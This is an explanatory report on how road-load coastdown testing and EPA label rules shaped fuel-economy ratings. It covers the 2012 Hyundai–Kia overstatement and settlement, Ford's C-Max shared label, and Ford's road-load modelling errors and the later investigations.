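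Averaging more runs doesn't remove errors that affect every run the same way, such as a wind gauge that reads low all day or a test car that came off the assembly line with unusually free bearings. An EPA audit uses a different car, usually on a different day and perhaps a different track, so its result could differ from an honest manufacturer's figure by a few percent. EPA has to allow for that difference before it accuses anyone, so a manufacturer that understates road load by 2% or 3% can go undetected.

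### What EPA tightened

EPA sent manufacturers new guidance, effective from model year 2017, on 23 February 2015, after Hyundai, Kia, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and BMW's Mini brand had all had to lower ratings. Autoblog (2015) reported that the guidance covered the test car's mileage and the age of its tyres. Newman's *EPA Announces New Fuel-Economy Test Guidelines* reports that it also covered tyre wear and breaking in the car. The older procedure had left these decisions largely to the manufacturer.

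The letter also described how EPA audits the road load of production cars each year. In a statement quoted by Autoblog, EPA introduced a new method for examining road load "over a broad range of vehicle speeds", which suggests that earlier audits covered a narrower range. Checking a single speed would once have made sense, because older dynamometers could reproduce a car's road load at only one speed. It is no longer enough with a three-coefficient curve, because a reported curve can be right at 50 mph and too low at 70.

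According to Newman, Chris Grundler, who ran EPA's transportation office, told the Detroit News that the industry was "paying more attention". However, the law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out that the guidelines lacked the force of a formal rule.

Four days before the letter's date, EPA had confirmed that manufacturers could keep using alternatives to the track test. A table of technical corrections in EPA's *Amendments Related to* (2015) describes the option as existing practice and makes it subject to "good engineering judgment and EPA confirmatory testing". Confirmatory testing works as a safeguard here only if EPA measures the road load itself.

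The guidance has since gained some legal force through the SAE standard. SAE International revised J2263, *Road Load Measurement Using Onboard Anemometry and Coastdown Techniques*, in May 2020, partly to align it with the 2015 letter, according to the standard's abstract. The federal rule, which EPA last amended in April 2024, let manufacturers keep testing to the 2008 edition only until model year 2026, so that part of the guidance took about a decade to become a requirement.

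The change may reach some cars slowly, because the rule's cut-off applies to testing and manufacturers can often reuse results from earlier vehicles. A Toyota filing from April 2026, in EPA's *Certification Summary Information Report* (2026), lists a model year 2018 Camry among its test vehicles. If manufacturers can also carry over old road-load coefficients, some new cars could keep figures from the 2008 procedure for years.

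The repeal of the greenhouse gas standard in February 2026 left the coastdown rules in place. EPA's (2026) memorandum on the changes lists six parts of the federal regulations, but not part 1066, which contains the coastdown sections. Those sections were still in eCFR's *Vehicle-Testing Procedures* in July 2026. Manufacturers still have to supply representative road-load figures for the cars they certify.

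## Hyundai and Kia, 2012

In 2012 EPA ran its own coastdown tests on Hyundai and Kia cars and found road loads 14% to 54% higher than the companies had reported. The two brands belong to the same group and shared a testing operation, so one faulty procedure affected 13 models. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2019) called the overstatement of fuel economy by far the largest in history.

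### The 40-mpg campaign

Late in 2010 Hyundai launched a new Elantra, a compact sedan, with a highway rating of 40 mpg. Some rivals also offered a car with that rating, but only as a special version, such as the Chevrolet Cruze Eco. Hyundai promised "40 mpg highway on all models" in its launch material. Autoblog's *2011 Hyundai Elantra gets 40 mpg, no asterisks* (2010) described the company's "Save the Asterisks" campaign, which promoted this difference by joking that other carmakers were wasting asterisks on their window stickers.

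Hyundai then started publishing its monthly sales of 40-mpg cars and challenged its competitors to do the same. John Krafcik, who ran Hyundai's US company, said in Green Car Reports' *Hyundai Drops the Gloves, Will Call Out Sales of 40 MPG Cars* that what counted was "how many 40-mpg vehicles consumers actually buy". Hyundai eventually boasted of four 40-mpg models.

The campaign relied on the highway figure, which is the most sensitive to road load. The sticker shows whole numbers, so a small coastdown error could decide whether a model qualified. According to Gardner Business Media's *Hyundai, Kia Overstated Fuel Economy Claims*, three of the four models should have been rated at 37 or 38 mpg.

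### The audit

Early in 2012, EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor audited a 2012 Elantra and got results that didn't match Hyundai's. The agency had already received complaints from drivers about the company's mileage figures. It then extended the investigation to other Hyundai and Kia models.

EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) explains that testers in the audit programme ran coastdowns on production cars from many manufacturers. An ordinary confirmatory test with Hyundai's own coefficients would have missed the error.

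The range of 14% to 54% comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2014) and applies to the cars EPA tested. The percentages are relative to the reported figures, so the companies had reported road loads 12% to 35% below the true ones. The imaginary sedan from the earlier examples meets 85.5 pounds of resistance at 50 mph. Its application would list 75 pounds with the smallest error in EPA's range and 56 pounds with the largest. Both errors are much larger than the few percent by which an honest manufacturer's figure might differ from an audit.

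Hyundai and Kia cooperated once they learned of the problem, and EPA approved a new Hyundai testing programme in October 2012. On 2 November, EPA and the companies announced lower ratings for most 2012 and 2013 Hyundai and Kia models. In its announcement, which The National Law Review reprinted, EPA said it had required a manufacturer to relabel a vehicle only twice since 2000. It had never before found such large errors in so many vehicles from one company.

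### Four ways to lower a measured road load

EPA then examined how the companies had run their coastdown tests and described four practices, each of which makes a car appear to roll more easily than it does.

The companies tested only at temperatures that let their cars coast farther and faster. Warmth reduces drag from air, tyres and oil. The correction to 68°F should cancel this advantage, but a standard correction can't fit every tyre and gearbox perfectly. If it is too small for a particular car, a company that always tests in warm weather will report a road load that is too low.

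Hyundai and Kia specially prepared their tyres before testing. Sung Hwan Cho, who headed the group's US technical centres, told reporters, for example, that the companies had broken in the tyres on a test track instead of under simulated public-road conditions (Mays, 2012, *Hyundai, Kia Mileage Mishap*). Well-worn tyres roll more easily, which lowers the measured road load.

Hyundai and Kia ran many coastdowns and used the more favourable results instead of averaging all of them. In the earlier example of 16 runs, this kind of selection made the road load 3% to 7% too low.

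**Tailwinds.** EPA found that Hyundai and Kia sometimes relied mainly on runs with a tailwind, so runs in the other direction couldn't cancel the wind's effect. If every run had a 5 mph tailwind and nobody corrected for it, the imaginary sedan's measured road load at 60 mph would be 9% too low. If one run in four had an equal headwind instead, the error would be 4%.

These effects add up. Suppose the sedan's maker uses tyres with 10% less resistance, runs every test with a 5 mph tailwind and averages only the better half of the runs. The reported road load at 60 mph would be about 89 pounds instead of 105. The true figure would then be 18% higher than the reported one, which is within EPA's range even without any gain from temperature.

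An error of 54% is harder to explain. Even with a 15 mph tailwind on every run, the same calculation gives only 43%. The companies may have used some of these practices more aggressively than the example assumes, or something else may have gone wrong. Hyundai later mentioned a separate data-processing error. EPA's account doesn't show how much each practice contributed.

### The corrected labels

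The table shows one version of each of five models. The city and highway ratings are from EPA, and the combined ratings are from F&I and Showroom's *Hyundai, Kia Overestimated Fuel Economy* (2012). The last column shows how much more fuel each car would use on the highway at the new rating than at the old one.

| Model (automatic) | City mpg | Highway mpg | Combined mpg | Extra gallons per 100 highway miles |
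|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Accent | 30 → 28 | 40 → 37 | 33 → 31 | 0.20 |
| Hyundai Elantra | 29 → 28 | 40 → 38 | 33 → 32 | 0.13 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe Sport 2.4, two-wheel drive | 22 → 21 | 33 → 29 | 26 → 24 | 0.42 |
| Kia Rio | 30 → 28 | 40 → 36 | 33 → 31 | 0.28 |
| Kia Soul 2.0 | 26 → 23 | 34 → 28 | 29 → 25 | 0.63 |

The Soul had the largest correction. Its rated highway fuel consumption rose from 2.94 to 3.57 gallons per 100 miles. Based on the combined ratings, an owner who drove 15,000 miles a year would use about 83 more gallons than the old sticker indicated. For the Elantra, which prompted the investigation, the difference was about 14 gallons.

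In every row, the highway rating fell by a larger percentage than the city rating, as expected from a road-load error. The Santa Fe's highway rating fell 12%, while its city rating fell less than 5%.

We can also estimate the laboratory results from the stickers. If the two-test label equations applied to these cars, the Elantra's highway test result fell from about 59 mpg to 56, so it used 6% more fuel. The Soul's fell from about 49 to 40, or 24% more fuel. At the earlier estimate of 0.013 gallons per 100 miles for each pound of resistance, the Soul's coefficients would have left out about 37 pounds. That is probably too many, because each pound adds more to fuel use than the estimate assumes. Even half that would be a large error for a small car, and the Soul was probably near the top of EPA's range.

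Most of the corrections were smaller. Of about 900,000 cars already sold, 580,000 had their combined rating cut by 1 mpg, 240,000 by 2 and 80,000 by 3 or 4, according to a second report by Gardner Business Media. The Hyundai Genesis R-Spec kept its city and highway ratings, but its combined rating fell from 19 to 18 because the change was large enough to alter only that figure after rounding.

### Why each car counted as a violation

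The government sued on 3 November 2014 and filed a settlement the same day. The federal claim was about certificates of conformity rather than misleading window stickers.

A certificate covers only cars that match the manufacturer's application "in all material respects". Manufacturers must describe road load in that application, and road load affects emissions, so the government treated it as material. The cars Hyundai and Kia sold had a higher road load than their applications described. The government therefore argued that no certificate covered those cars. The Clean Air Act prohibits selling a new car without a certificate, and each sale was a separate violation with a maximum penalty of $37,500.

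The theoretical maximum civil penalty for 1,181,776 cars was about $44 billion. The companies settled for $100 million, plus the loss of greenhouse gas credits. A court was unlikely to impose anything near the maximum, but it gives an idea of the government's bargaining position.

A mismatch with the application was also enough to support this claim. The government didn't have to prove that any car exceeded an emission limit or that anyone meant to deceive EPA, both of which would have been difficult.

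California joined the suit with a different claim. The state had exempted the two companies from its own greenhouse gas requirements as small-volume manufacturers, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Hyundai Kia Settlement*. It sued them for not following the specified test procedure, a violation that carried a penalty of $50 for each car sold in the state.

### 900,000 cars or 1.2 million?

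The two usual counts of affected cars differ by more than 280,000, and the larger one covers fewer model years.

| | Announcement, November 2012 | Complaint, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 900,000 | 1,181,776 |
| Model years | 2011–2013 | 2012–2013 |
| Models | 13 | 6 |
| What it counts | Cars sold by 31 October 2012 whose ratings fell | All cars sold from the listed test groups |

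The companies' count stops at the end of October 2012, when 2013 models were still on sale. Dealers put corrected stickers on their unsold cars, so later buyers saw the right mileage. But the new stickers didn't change the road load in the original application, so under the government's theory those cars still lacked a valid certificate.

The complaint also excludes 2011 models, because the federal greenhouse gas standard began with model year 2012. It omits seven models with corrected labels, including the Tucson, Sorento and Sportage. These omissions lower the complaint's count, so more than 280,000 of the cars it does include must have been missing from the 2012 figure. Those cars were probably sold later, although the government doesn't break its total down by date. Gillingham and colleagues counted about 1.6 million sales of the affected models between August 2011 and June 2014, which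 supports this explanation.

The government didn't explain why it left out the seven models, but the settlement resolved its claims over them and over the 2011 cars.

Two other numbers cause confusion. Fox Business' *Hyundai, Kia overstated mileage on over 1 million cars* shows that the 2012 headlines about "over 1 million" cars included about 172,000 sold in Canada. Kia Motors America (2013) gave a figure of about 300,000, which covers only Kia cars and leaves roughly 600,000 for Hyundai.

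The 1,181,776 cars in the complaint came from 13 test groups, an average of about 90,000 cars per group. One group included the 2013 Accent, Veloster, Rio and a version of the Soul. Because each group covered so many cars, a few bad sets of coefficients were enough to affect more than a million buyers.

### Error, interpretation or cheating

In 2012 the companies blamed "procedural errors" at their joint testing operation in Korea. W. C. Yang, their chief technology officer, apologised for the errors, and Krafcik told the Detroit News that the company had inadvertently misstated its ratings.

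Cho explained that Hyundai and Kia had launched many models within a few years and, in trying to make their testing more efficient, had added steps that differed from EPA's recommendations. He also said that some parts of the procedure needed interpretation anyway. According to Mays, the companies had changed their procedure in 2010. That date fits the corrected labels, which start with a few 2011 models, including the Elantra that launched the 40-mpg campaign.

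Hyundai was more defensive by the time of the settlement. In its statement, which Autoblog published in full, it admitted to a "data processing error related to the coastdown testing method". It attributed everything else to its reading of rules that gave manufacturers "broad latitude" over test conditions, and maintained that its process was consistent with those rules. It also complained that EPA allowed a wide range of temperatures and tyre conditions.

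Attorney General Eric Holder used much stronger language. In *Remarks For Attorney General Eric H. Holder, Jr. Press Conference Announcing Settlement*, he accused the companies of "cherry-picking data" and said the fine would show that "cheating is not profitable". The government's complaint was more restrained. It described improper selection of results and conduct "contrary to good engineering judgment and practice", but didn't accuse any named employee of planning to deceive EPA.

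Hyundai and Kia settled the case without a court ruling on any question of fact or law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree* (2014), they denied the violations and admitted no liability. Judge Tanya Chutkan approved the decree on 9 January 2015. Her opinion in *United States of America et al v. Hyundai Motor Company et al* (Chutkan, 2015) refers to "allegedly false reporting" and concludes that the settlement was fair and reasonable, which she could do without deciding whether the allegations were true.

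Hyundai's defence is stronger on temperature and tyres than on its selection of test runs. The rules left a lot of room for interpretation on both temperature and tyres, and EPA tightened its guidance on tyre wear and vehicle break-in only in 2015. Choosing tailwind runs is much harder to see as an interpretation of the rules, because a result that relies mostly on one direction defeats the purpose of driving in both. Picking the best runs from a larger set is also hard to defend as a way to estimate a car's normal road load.

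All four practices also favoured the companies. Random mistakes should sometimes make a car look worse, so a series of innocent errors is unlikely, but this doesn't prove a plan to deceive. Engineers who need to certify many cars quickly, for a company that advertises 40 mpg, could pick the favourable option every time and believe that each choice was acceptable. "Nobody is trying to con anyone," Andrew Smart of SAE International told Mays in 2012, but that was two years before the government published its list of practices.

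### What the companies had to change

The decree required Hyundai and Kia to set up an "independent certification group". The group was part of the companies, but its members could have no role in vehicle development. At least one member had to come from the companies' technical centre in the United States.

By January 2016 the new group had to take charge of certification testing. It would take custody of the test cars, confirm that they represented the cars on sale, train the staff and check all data before they went to EPA. The companies also had to revise their coastdown protocol and explain to EPA what they had changed since November 2012.

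Another requirement was a central database of coastdown results. The group had to periodically compare results from similar cars and look for figures that seemed out of line. This could catch a mistake on a single model, but probably not a bias that affected every model equally.

Until these reforms were complete, the companies had to audit their own production cars. For model years 2015 and 2016, they had to pick one car at random from the best-selling version of each model and run a coastdown on it. The decree lists 20 models for 2015 and 21 for 2016. Each car needed about 4,000 miles on it, or 3,000 to 10,000 for a hybrid, and the testers had to check that its tyres, weight, ride height and wheel alignment matched the design.

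The audits had to take place in the United States, and the team had to be separate from the people who did the original certification work. Its members also couldn't know the original coastdown results. Withholding the results is sensible for a test that involves so much judgement, because a tester who knows that the application lists 75 pounds may stop when a run gives 76 and keep going when it gives 85, without any intention to cheat.

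The audits still had weaknesses. The auditors worked for the companies and got the cars from them. One car per model is a small sample, and the decree does not specify how far an audit result must differ from the certified figure before someone has to act.

The auditors also had to use the same coastdown protocol as the certification team. This made the two results comparable, but any bias in the protocol would have affected both. To find such a bias, EPA would have to examine how the companies calculated the reported coefficients from their track data, so the decree required the companies to give EPA the raw data behind the road loads in every 2015 and 2016 application. For the audits, they also had to report the time of each test, the temperature at its start and finish, and the data from each coastdown, which would make it harder to hide that they had chosen favorable weather or runs.

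## The Ford C-Max Hybrid, 2013

Ford introduced the C-Max Hybrid, a tall five-door hatchback, for model year 2013 with a rating of 47 mpg in the city, on the highway and combined. EPA tested the car that year and got 43 mpg combined. Hyundai and Kia's wrong ratings had come from bad coastdown tests, but Ford had followed EPA's regulations, which allowed it to use the 47 mpg from tests of the Fusion Hybrid sedan for both cars.

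Ford built an advertising campaign around the 47 mpg figure. Buyers later sued, and *In re Ford Fusion and C-MAX Fuel Economy Litigation* (Karas, 2015), a federal judge's opinion, summarises their allegations. Ford filled giant screens in Times Square with "47" and ran "47 Challenges" over 47 days. Its share of the US hybrid market rose from 3% in mid-2012 to 16% by the end of the year. Several advertisements compared the C-Max with the Toyota Prius v, a hybrid wagon rated at 44 mpg city, 40 highway and 42 combined, and promised 7 mpg more on the highway. By EPA's figures, both cars got 40 mpg on the highway.

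Under federal advertising rules, a manufacturer that mentions mpg in an advertisement must include the EPA estimate, so a wrong label value also appears in the advertising.

### How a car gets a label without a test

The general label rule lets cars with the same engine, transmission and weight class share one set of test results. According to Autoblog, Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, told reporters that EPA created the rule because testing every vehicle "would have been impractical". The manufacturer tests the version it expects to sell most, which here was the Fusion.

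The rule assumes that such cars use almost the same amount of fuel. EPA (2013) defended this assumption as historically accurate and dated the rule to 1977. The year 1977 is probably the first model year the rule covered, because EPA published the original labelling regulations in November 1976 (eCFR, *Fuel Economy Labeling*).

The eCFR text calls each group of such cars a "base level". A model that comes in more than one base level gets the average of their results, weighted by projected sales. Body shape plays no part in the grouping. EPA's own worked example, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sample Fuel Economy Label Calculation*, shows what this can lead to. An imaginary company called Mizer Motors sells the Ajax, the Dodo and the Boredom III with the same engine. The city figures for cars with a four-speed manual gearbox are:

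| Weight class | Cars tested | Base level result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 pounds | Ajax: 16.1 mpg | 16.1 mpg |
| 4,000 pounds | Ajax: 15.0 mpg; Boredom III: 14.2 mpg | 14.7 mpg |

Mizer expects 40% of its manual Dodos to fall in the lighter class and 60% in the heavier one. The Dodo's city rating is therefore:

1 / (0.40 / 16.1 + 0.60 / 14.7) = 15.2 mpg

In the regulation's worked example, the Dodo's label shows 15 mpg, although its manufacturer, Mizer, never tested a Dodo. The regulation acknowledges this and states that the model of the test car "makes no difference".

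EPA's own example includes a car, the Boredom III, with a higher rating than its test result supports. All the manual Boredom IIIs are in the heavier class, and the one that Mizer tested got 14.2 mpg, which would round to 14. But the Ajax did better, and the average of 14.7 gives the Boredom III a rating of 15.

The C-Max's own air drag had no effect on its label, because the label depended entirely on the Fusion. The regulations do have a narrower category, the "subconfiguration", which separates cars by test weight, road load and other factors. However, a manufacturer normally has to test only the best-selling subconfiguration in each base level.

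The general label rule determines which car the manufacturer has to test, and the two-test label equations determine how it converts the results into label values. Ford could have tested a C-Max and still used the equations. The rule and the equations are easy to confuse, and Karas's opinion treats them as one method.

### When manufacturers choose separate labels

Ford could have given the C-Max its own label from the start. A manufacturer can always lower a label value it considers unrepresentative. Under the eCFR's *Procedures for Calculating Fuel Economy and Carbon-Related Exhaust Emission Values*, it can also split a model off from its base level "to highlight the fuel efficiency" of a design. The new model needs its own name and test data for every version.

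The rules therefore let manufacturers separate a model that does better than the rest of its family and advertise the result, but don't require them to separate one that does worse. A company that always chose the more flattering option would have ratings that were too high on average, without breaking a rule or reporting a false test result.

Toyota did not use this freedom and labelled its Prius versions separately, according to Mays in *EPA to Update Procedures to Keep Up With Industry*. The standard Prius was rated at 51 mpg city and 48 highway, or about 50 combined, compared with 42 for the larger Prius v. Ford's advertisements thus compared a rating borrowed from a sedan with one that Toyota had lowered to suit the Prius v.

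### EPA's test

EPA tested the C-Max after drivers complained about its mileage. The agency's ordinary confirmatory testing would probably have missed the problem, because the C-Max's label was based on tests of the Fusion, and repeating those tests would not have measured the C-Max's mileage.

EPA acquired a C-Max and drove it 4,000 miles to break it in, according to its *Revised Fuel Economy Label Estimates for 2013 Ford C-Max* (2013). That is the standard mileage in the regulations, so Ford couldn't dismiss the result by arguing that the car was too new. The regulations require manufacturers to convert results from cars with more than 6,200 miles to their equivalent at 4,000, which lowers the mpg figure by 3% for a car with 10,000 miles.

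In July 2013 Ford had released a software update that was supposed to improve the mileage of its 2013 hybrids. EPA measured the C-Max with and without it:

| | Combined mpg | City mpg | Highway mpg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| EPA's result with the update | 43 | 45 | 40 |
| EPA's result without the update | 41 | 42 | 40 |

The new label used the better results because Ford was installing the update on its unsold cars and offering it to existing owners. An owner who skipped the update had a car that got 41 mpg, 2 mpg less than even the corrected label.

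The software update improved the city result by 3 mpg and left the highway result unchanged. Software can change when a hybrid runs its engine, but it can't reduce the body's aerodynamic drag. With the update installed, the C-Max used 17% more fuel on the highway than its original label indicated and 4% more in the city. We would expect a difference in road load to produce a larger gap on the highway.

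EPA attributed the gap to the C-Max's aerodynamics. This is plausible, but the difference in shape would have to be very large. If we reverse the two-test equation for highway mpg, a drop from 47 to 40 on the label corresponds to about 0.29 more gallons per 100 miles in the laboratory. If a hybrid turns 35% of its fuel's energy into motion, the C-Max would have had about 17 pounds more resistance than the Fusion. The imaginary sedan from the earlier examples meets 40 pounds of air drag at 50 mph, so the C-Max would have needed roughly 40% more drag than that sedan.

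Part of the gap arose because the Fusion's rating was also wrong. According to EPA, a second correction in 2014, for errors in Ford's own road-load figures, lowered the C-Max's combined rating from 43 to 40 mpg and the Fusion's from 47 to 42. On those later figures, a shared label based on correct Fusion data would have overstated the C-Max's fuel economy by 2 mpg. The other 5 mpg of the original error came from the Fusion's inflated rating.

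### Does the rule fail only for efficient cars?

EPA argued in 2013 that the rule still worked for the vast majority of vehicles and failed for the C-Max because highly efficient cars use so little fuel. A small increase in consumption then has a large effect on mpg:

new mpg = 100 / (100 / old mpg + extra gallons per 100 miles)

The table applies the same increases to a 47-mpg hybrid and a 25-mpg conventional car.

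| Extra gallons per 100 miles | 47-mpg car | 25-mpg car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45.9 | 24.7 |
| 0.10 | 44.9 | 24.4 |
| 0.20 (the C-Max's combined error) | 43.0 | 23.8 |
| 0.37 (the C-Max's highway error) | 40.0 | 22.9 |

For small increases in fuel use, the loss in mpg is proportional to the square of the car's mpg, so the hybrid loses about three and a half times as much as the conventional car. Rounding can also hide the error on the conventional car. An extra 0.05 gallons would leave its sticker at 25 mpg but lower the hybrid's to 46.

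But part of this difference comes from the mpg unit. An extra 0.20 gallons per 100 miles costs either driver $111 over 15,000 miles at $3.70 a gallon. The buyer of the conventional car is less likely to notice, though, because that car's rating is wrong by only about 1 mpg.

The table also assumes that both cars need the same amount of extra fuel, but if a difference in body shape added the same drag to both, the more efficient car would need less. Suppose the hybrid turns 35% of its fuel's energy into motion and the conventional car 25%, and each has 10 pounds more drag than the car its maker tested. The hybrid then uses an extra 0.17 gallons per 100 miles and falls from 47 to 43.6 mpg. The conventional car uses an extra 0.23 gallons and falls from 25 to 23.6 mpg.

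The hybrid's mpg rating is further off, but the label understates the conventional car's annual fuel use by about 10 gallons more than it does the hybrid's. EPA was right that a shared label distorts a hybrid's mpg more, but that doesn't show the rule was accurate enough for conventional cars, which could have equally expensive errors that few people would notice.

EPA's other explanation was that carmakers had only recently begun to share hybrid systems across models. Until 2013, they had mostly put each high-efficiency system into a single model with its own label. Newer manufacturing methods made it easier to use the same engine and transmission in several bodies. EPA knew of only two such hybrid families, Ford's and Toyota's, and expected more.

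### Ford's response

Ford and EPA announced the lower label on the same day in August 2013. Ford said it "could continue to use EPA's General Label" for the C-Max but had decided to test and label the car separately. It had sold about 32,000 C-Max Hybrids by then. It promised $550 to each buyer and $325 to each lessee. The Fusion kept its 47-mpg rating for the time being.

Ford also argued that mileage varies more in hybrids than in conventional cars, because small differences in driving style and conditions affect how much the gasoline engine runs. This could explain why some owners got much better mileage than others, but not why EPA measured 43 mpg, since its laboratory used the standard driving cycles.

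Ford's changes to the 2014 model fit EPA's explanation better. To reduce air drag, Ford added deflectors at the tyres and rear liftgate, new mouldings beside the windscreen and a seal at the hood. It also changed the transmission gearing and switched to a lower-friction engine oil.

Ford and EPA both described the new label as voluntary, which is a little generous because Ford made the change after EPA had tested the car and found the rating too high. But EPA would have had difficulty accusing Ford of a violation, since the agency's own announcement said that Ford had used the Fusion's data "as allowed under EPA regulations". *Your Mileage May Vary*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, also said Ford had complied with "the letter of the law".

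Compliance with EPA's testing rules didn't end the buyers' lawsuit, which was about Ford's advertising. In November 2015 Karas dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue.

### The promised revision

EPA said in August 2013 that it would propose new labelling regulations. Mays reported that EPA's Chris Grundler told USA Today the agency would "update general-labeling regulations". EPA doesn't seem to have published such a proposal.

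The general label rule is still in 40 CFR part 600, and the eCFR text of July 2026 still defines a base level by engine, weight class and transmission class, with no mention of body shape or road load. EPA has amended the section containing that definition five times since its promise, most recently in February 2026. The minimum testing requirement is in section 600.010, which EPA did not amend from July 2011 until February 2026. That section still requires city and highway results only from the best-selling version in each base level. A manufacturer can therefore still base a hybrid hatchback's label on tests of a sedan if the two cars have the same engine, weight class and transmission class.

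The problem may have seemed less urgent once Ford gave the C-Max its own label, because every design in the two hybrid families then had its own. But this depended on choices by Ford and Toyota, and the rule doesn't require other automakers to make the same ones.

A limited revision could keep most of the rule's savings. For example, EPA could require a separate test for any model whose road load is more than 5% above that of the car its manufacturer tested. That requirement would have helped with the C-Max only if Ford had reported the road loads of both cars accurately, and the 2014 correction casts doubt on whether it did.

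In a statement that Mays published, EPA said it had moved more resources into its compliance programme over the previous year and was carrying out "a broader range of audit activities beyond dynamometer vehicle testing". It declined to disclose its precise audit rates.

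## Ford's errors in its own road-load models, 2014 and 2018–2021

Ford reported possible road-load errors to EPA twice, in 2014 and 2019. Both reports concerned the engineering models that Ford used to estimate road load without measuring every car on a track. The first report led to lower ratings for six vehicle models. A criminal investigation followed the second, but apparently no labels changed.

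### How a model replaced the track test

Ford expressed road load as "Total Road Load Horsepower", the power a car needs to overcome its resistance at a given speed. The imaginary sedan from the earlier examples needs 11.4 horsepower to overcome 85.5 pounds of resistance at 50 mph.

Ford (2014) said in its June announcement that it got this figure from engineering models, which it then checked with vehicle tests, including coastdowns. EPA's rules allow modelling, and Ford called it common in the industry.

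Some of the data came from a wind tunnel, where fans blow air past a stationary car and instruments measure the force on it. Automotive Engineering's *Ford Test-Protocol Error Causes EPA Ratings Revision* explains that engineers like wind tunnels because the results are repeatable, while wind and temperature vary on a track. But air flows differently around a car in a tunnel than on a road, so engineers have to convert the tunnel result into road drag. They can work out the conversion by comparing tunnel and track results for the same cars.

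Ford said a recent process change had caused an error in "how we correlate wind tunnel results" into its road-load model. Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, called the error a "misapplication" of wind-tunnel data.

Ford's explanation included no drag figures, but invented ones for the imaginary sedan show how such an error could work. The wind tunnel gives a drag coefficient of 0.25 and the track gives 0.28, so the conversion should add 12%. If the engineers leave it out, air drag at 50 mph comes out at 35.7 pounds instead of 40.0, and the total road load is 5% too low. Repeating the tunnel test wouldn't reveal the error, because it would give 0.25 again.

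The wind tunnel may not have been the only problem. According to EPA, Ford underestimated several factors, "including aerodynamics and tire friction". Ford's announcement doesn't mention a tyre error, and EPA doesn't explain how one arose.

Ford defended its models as normally "more reliable and consistent" than physical tests. They probably are more consistent, but a model with a wrong conversion repeats the same error for every car it covers. Ford found the error only because it regularly tested production cars on the track to check its models. In October 2013, a coastdown of a Fusion Hybrid didn't match the figure Ford had used on the dynamometer.

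### The six relabelled models

Ford confirmed the error in March 2014 and told EPA. Over the next three months, Ford and EPA carried out more than 100 laboratory and track tests. EPA supervised Ford's tests and ran some of its own in Ann Arbor to confirm the results. Ford also reviewed its other models to decide which needed testing.

On 12 June, Ford and EPA announced new ratings for the six models. Ford had sold or leased about 200,000 of the affected cars in the United States, and Automotive Engineering reports about 13,000 more in Canada. Ford promised to compensate US owners, but Nair told reporters that EPA hadn't fined the company.

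The table uses EPA's figures. The last column shows how much more fuel a car would burn in a year at its new combined rating, assuming 15,000 miles of driving. The ratings for the two Energi plug-in hybrids are for driving on gasoline.

| Model | City mpg | Highway mpg | Combined mpg | Extra gallons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln MKZ Hybrid | 45 → 38 | 45 → 37 | 45 → 38 | 61 |
| Fusion Energi and C-Max Energi | 44 → 40 | 41 → 36 | 43 → 38 | 46 |
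| Fusion Hybrid | 47 → 44 | 47 → 41 | 47 → 42 | 38 |
| C-Max Hybrid | 45 → 42 | 40 → 37 | 43 → 40 | 26 |
| Fiesta SFE, automatic | 30 → 28 | 41 → 38 | 34 → 32 | 28 |
| Fiesta, automatic | 29 → 27 | 39 → 37 | 32 → 31 | 15 |
| Fiesta SFE, manual | 32 → 31 | 45 → 43 | 37 → 36 | 11 |
| Fiesta, manual | 27 → 28 | 38 → 36 | 31 → 31 | 0 |

The changes in the Fusion Hybrid's ratings are fairly consistent with an error in air drag. Its rated fuel consumption rose by 0.15 gallons per 100 miles in the city and 0.31 on the highway. Air drag at 30 mph is about a third of its value at 50 mph, so such an error should change the city rating much less than the highway rating.

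Air drag alone can't explain the change for the Lincoln MKZ Hybrid, a luxury sedan, because its fuel consumption rose almost as much in the city (0.41 gallons per 100 miles) as on the highway (0.48). An error in tyre drag, which changes little with speed, could produce a more even increase, but it would have to be large. If we reverse the two-test label equation and assume that the hybrid turns 35% of its fuel's energy into motion, the city change corresponds to about 20 pounds of missing resistance, more than half the tyre drag of the imaginary sedan. Something besides road load may therefore have contributed to the MKZ's old rating.

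The manual Fiesta's city rating went up, which a correction for underestimated road load can't explain. Ordinary variation between tests, combined with rounding, could.

The second cut to the C-Max Hybrid's mpg rating matters most for judging EPA's re-tests. EPA's own test in 2013 had put the car at 43 mpg, which was 3 mpg too high. Most likely, EPA used Ford's road-load coefficients, so its result included Ford's error.

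Ford agreed to run "enhanced validation tests for future vehicles under EPA oversight" (EPA, 2014). According to Nair, these included additional coastdowns of both prototypes and production cars. Testing prototypes is more useful because it can expose an error before anyone buys the car.

### The employees' report of 2018

In September 2018 a group of Ford employees used an anonymous internal reporting system to question the company's modelling again (Dobush, 2019, *Ford Investigating Its Fuel Efficiency and Emissions Data after Employee Tip-Off*). Ford hired the law firm Sidley Austin and an independent laboratory to investigate.

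Ford told EPA about the matter on 18 February 2019 and the California Air Resources Board three days later, before making it public. Kim Pittel, the Ford executive in charge of environmental matters, said the company had found "potential concerns with how we calculate road load" (The Truth About Cars, *Ford Opens Investigation Into Fuel Economy Testing Procedure, Hires Outside Help*, 2019). The investigators would start with the 2019 Ranger, a midsize pickup, and then look at other vehicles.

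The Ranger had just gone on sale, so the employees had raised their concerns several months before most buyers could get one. Ford was advertising it as America's most fuel-efficient gasoline midsize pickup, with an "unsurpassed" combined rating of 23 mpg for the two-wheel-drive version. The word "unsurpassed" suggests a tie with at least one rival. If so, lowering the rating by 1 mpg would have put the Ranger behind.

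In April 2019 Ford disclosed that the US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times, Ford said in its filing that the investigation focused on "road load estimations, including analytical modeling and coastdown testing". Ford stressed that the case didn't involve a defeat device, the kind of software Volkswagen had used to cheat emissions tests.

### How the investigations ended

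| Agency | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Closed by February 2021, no further action |
| California Air Resources Board | Closed by February 2021, no further action |
| EPA | Closed shortly before 23 February 2022, no further action |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | Still open in February 2021; no outcome seems to be public |

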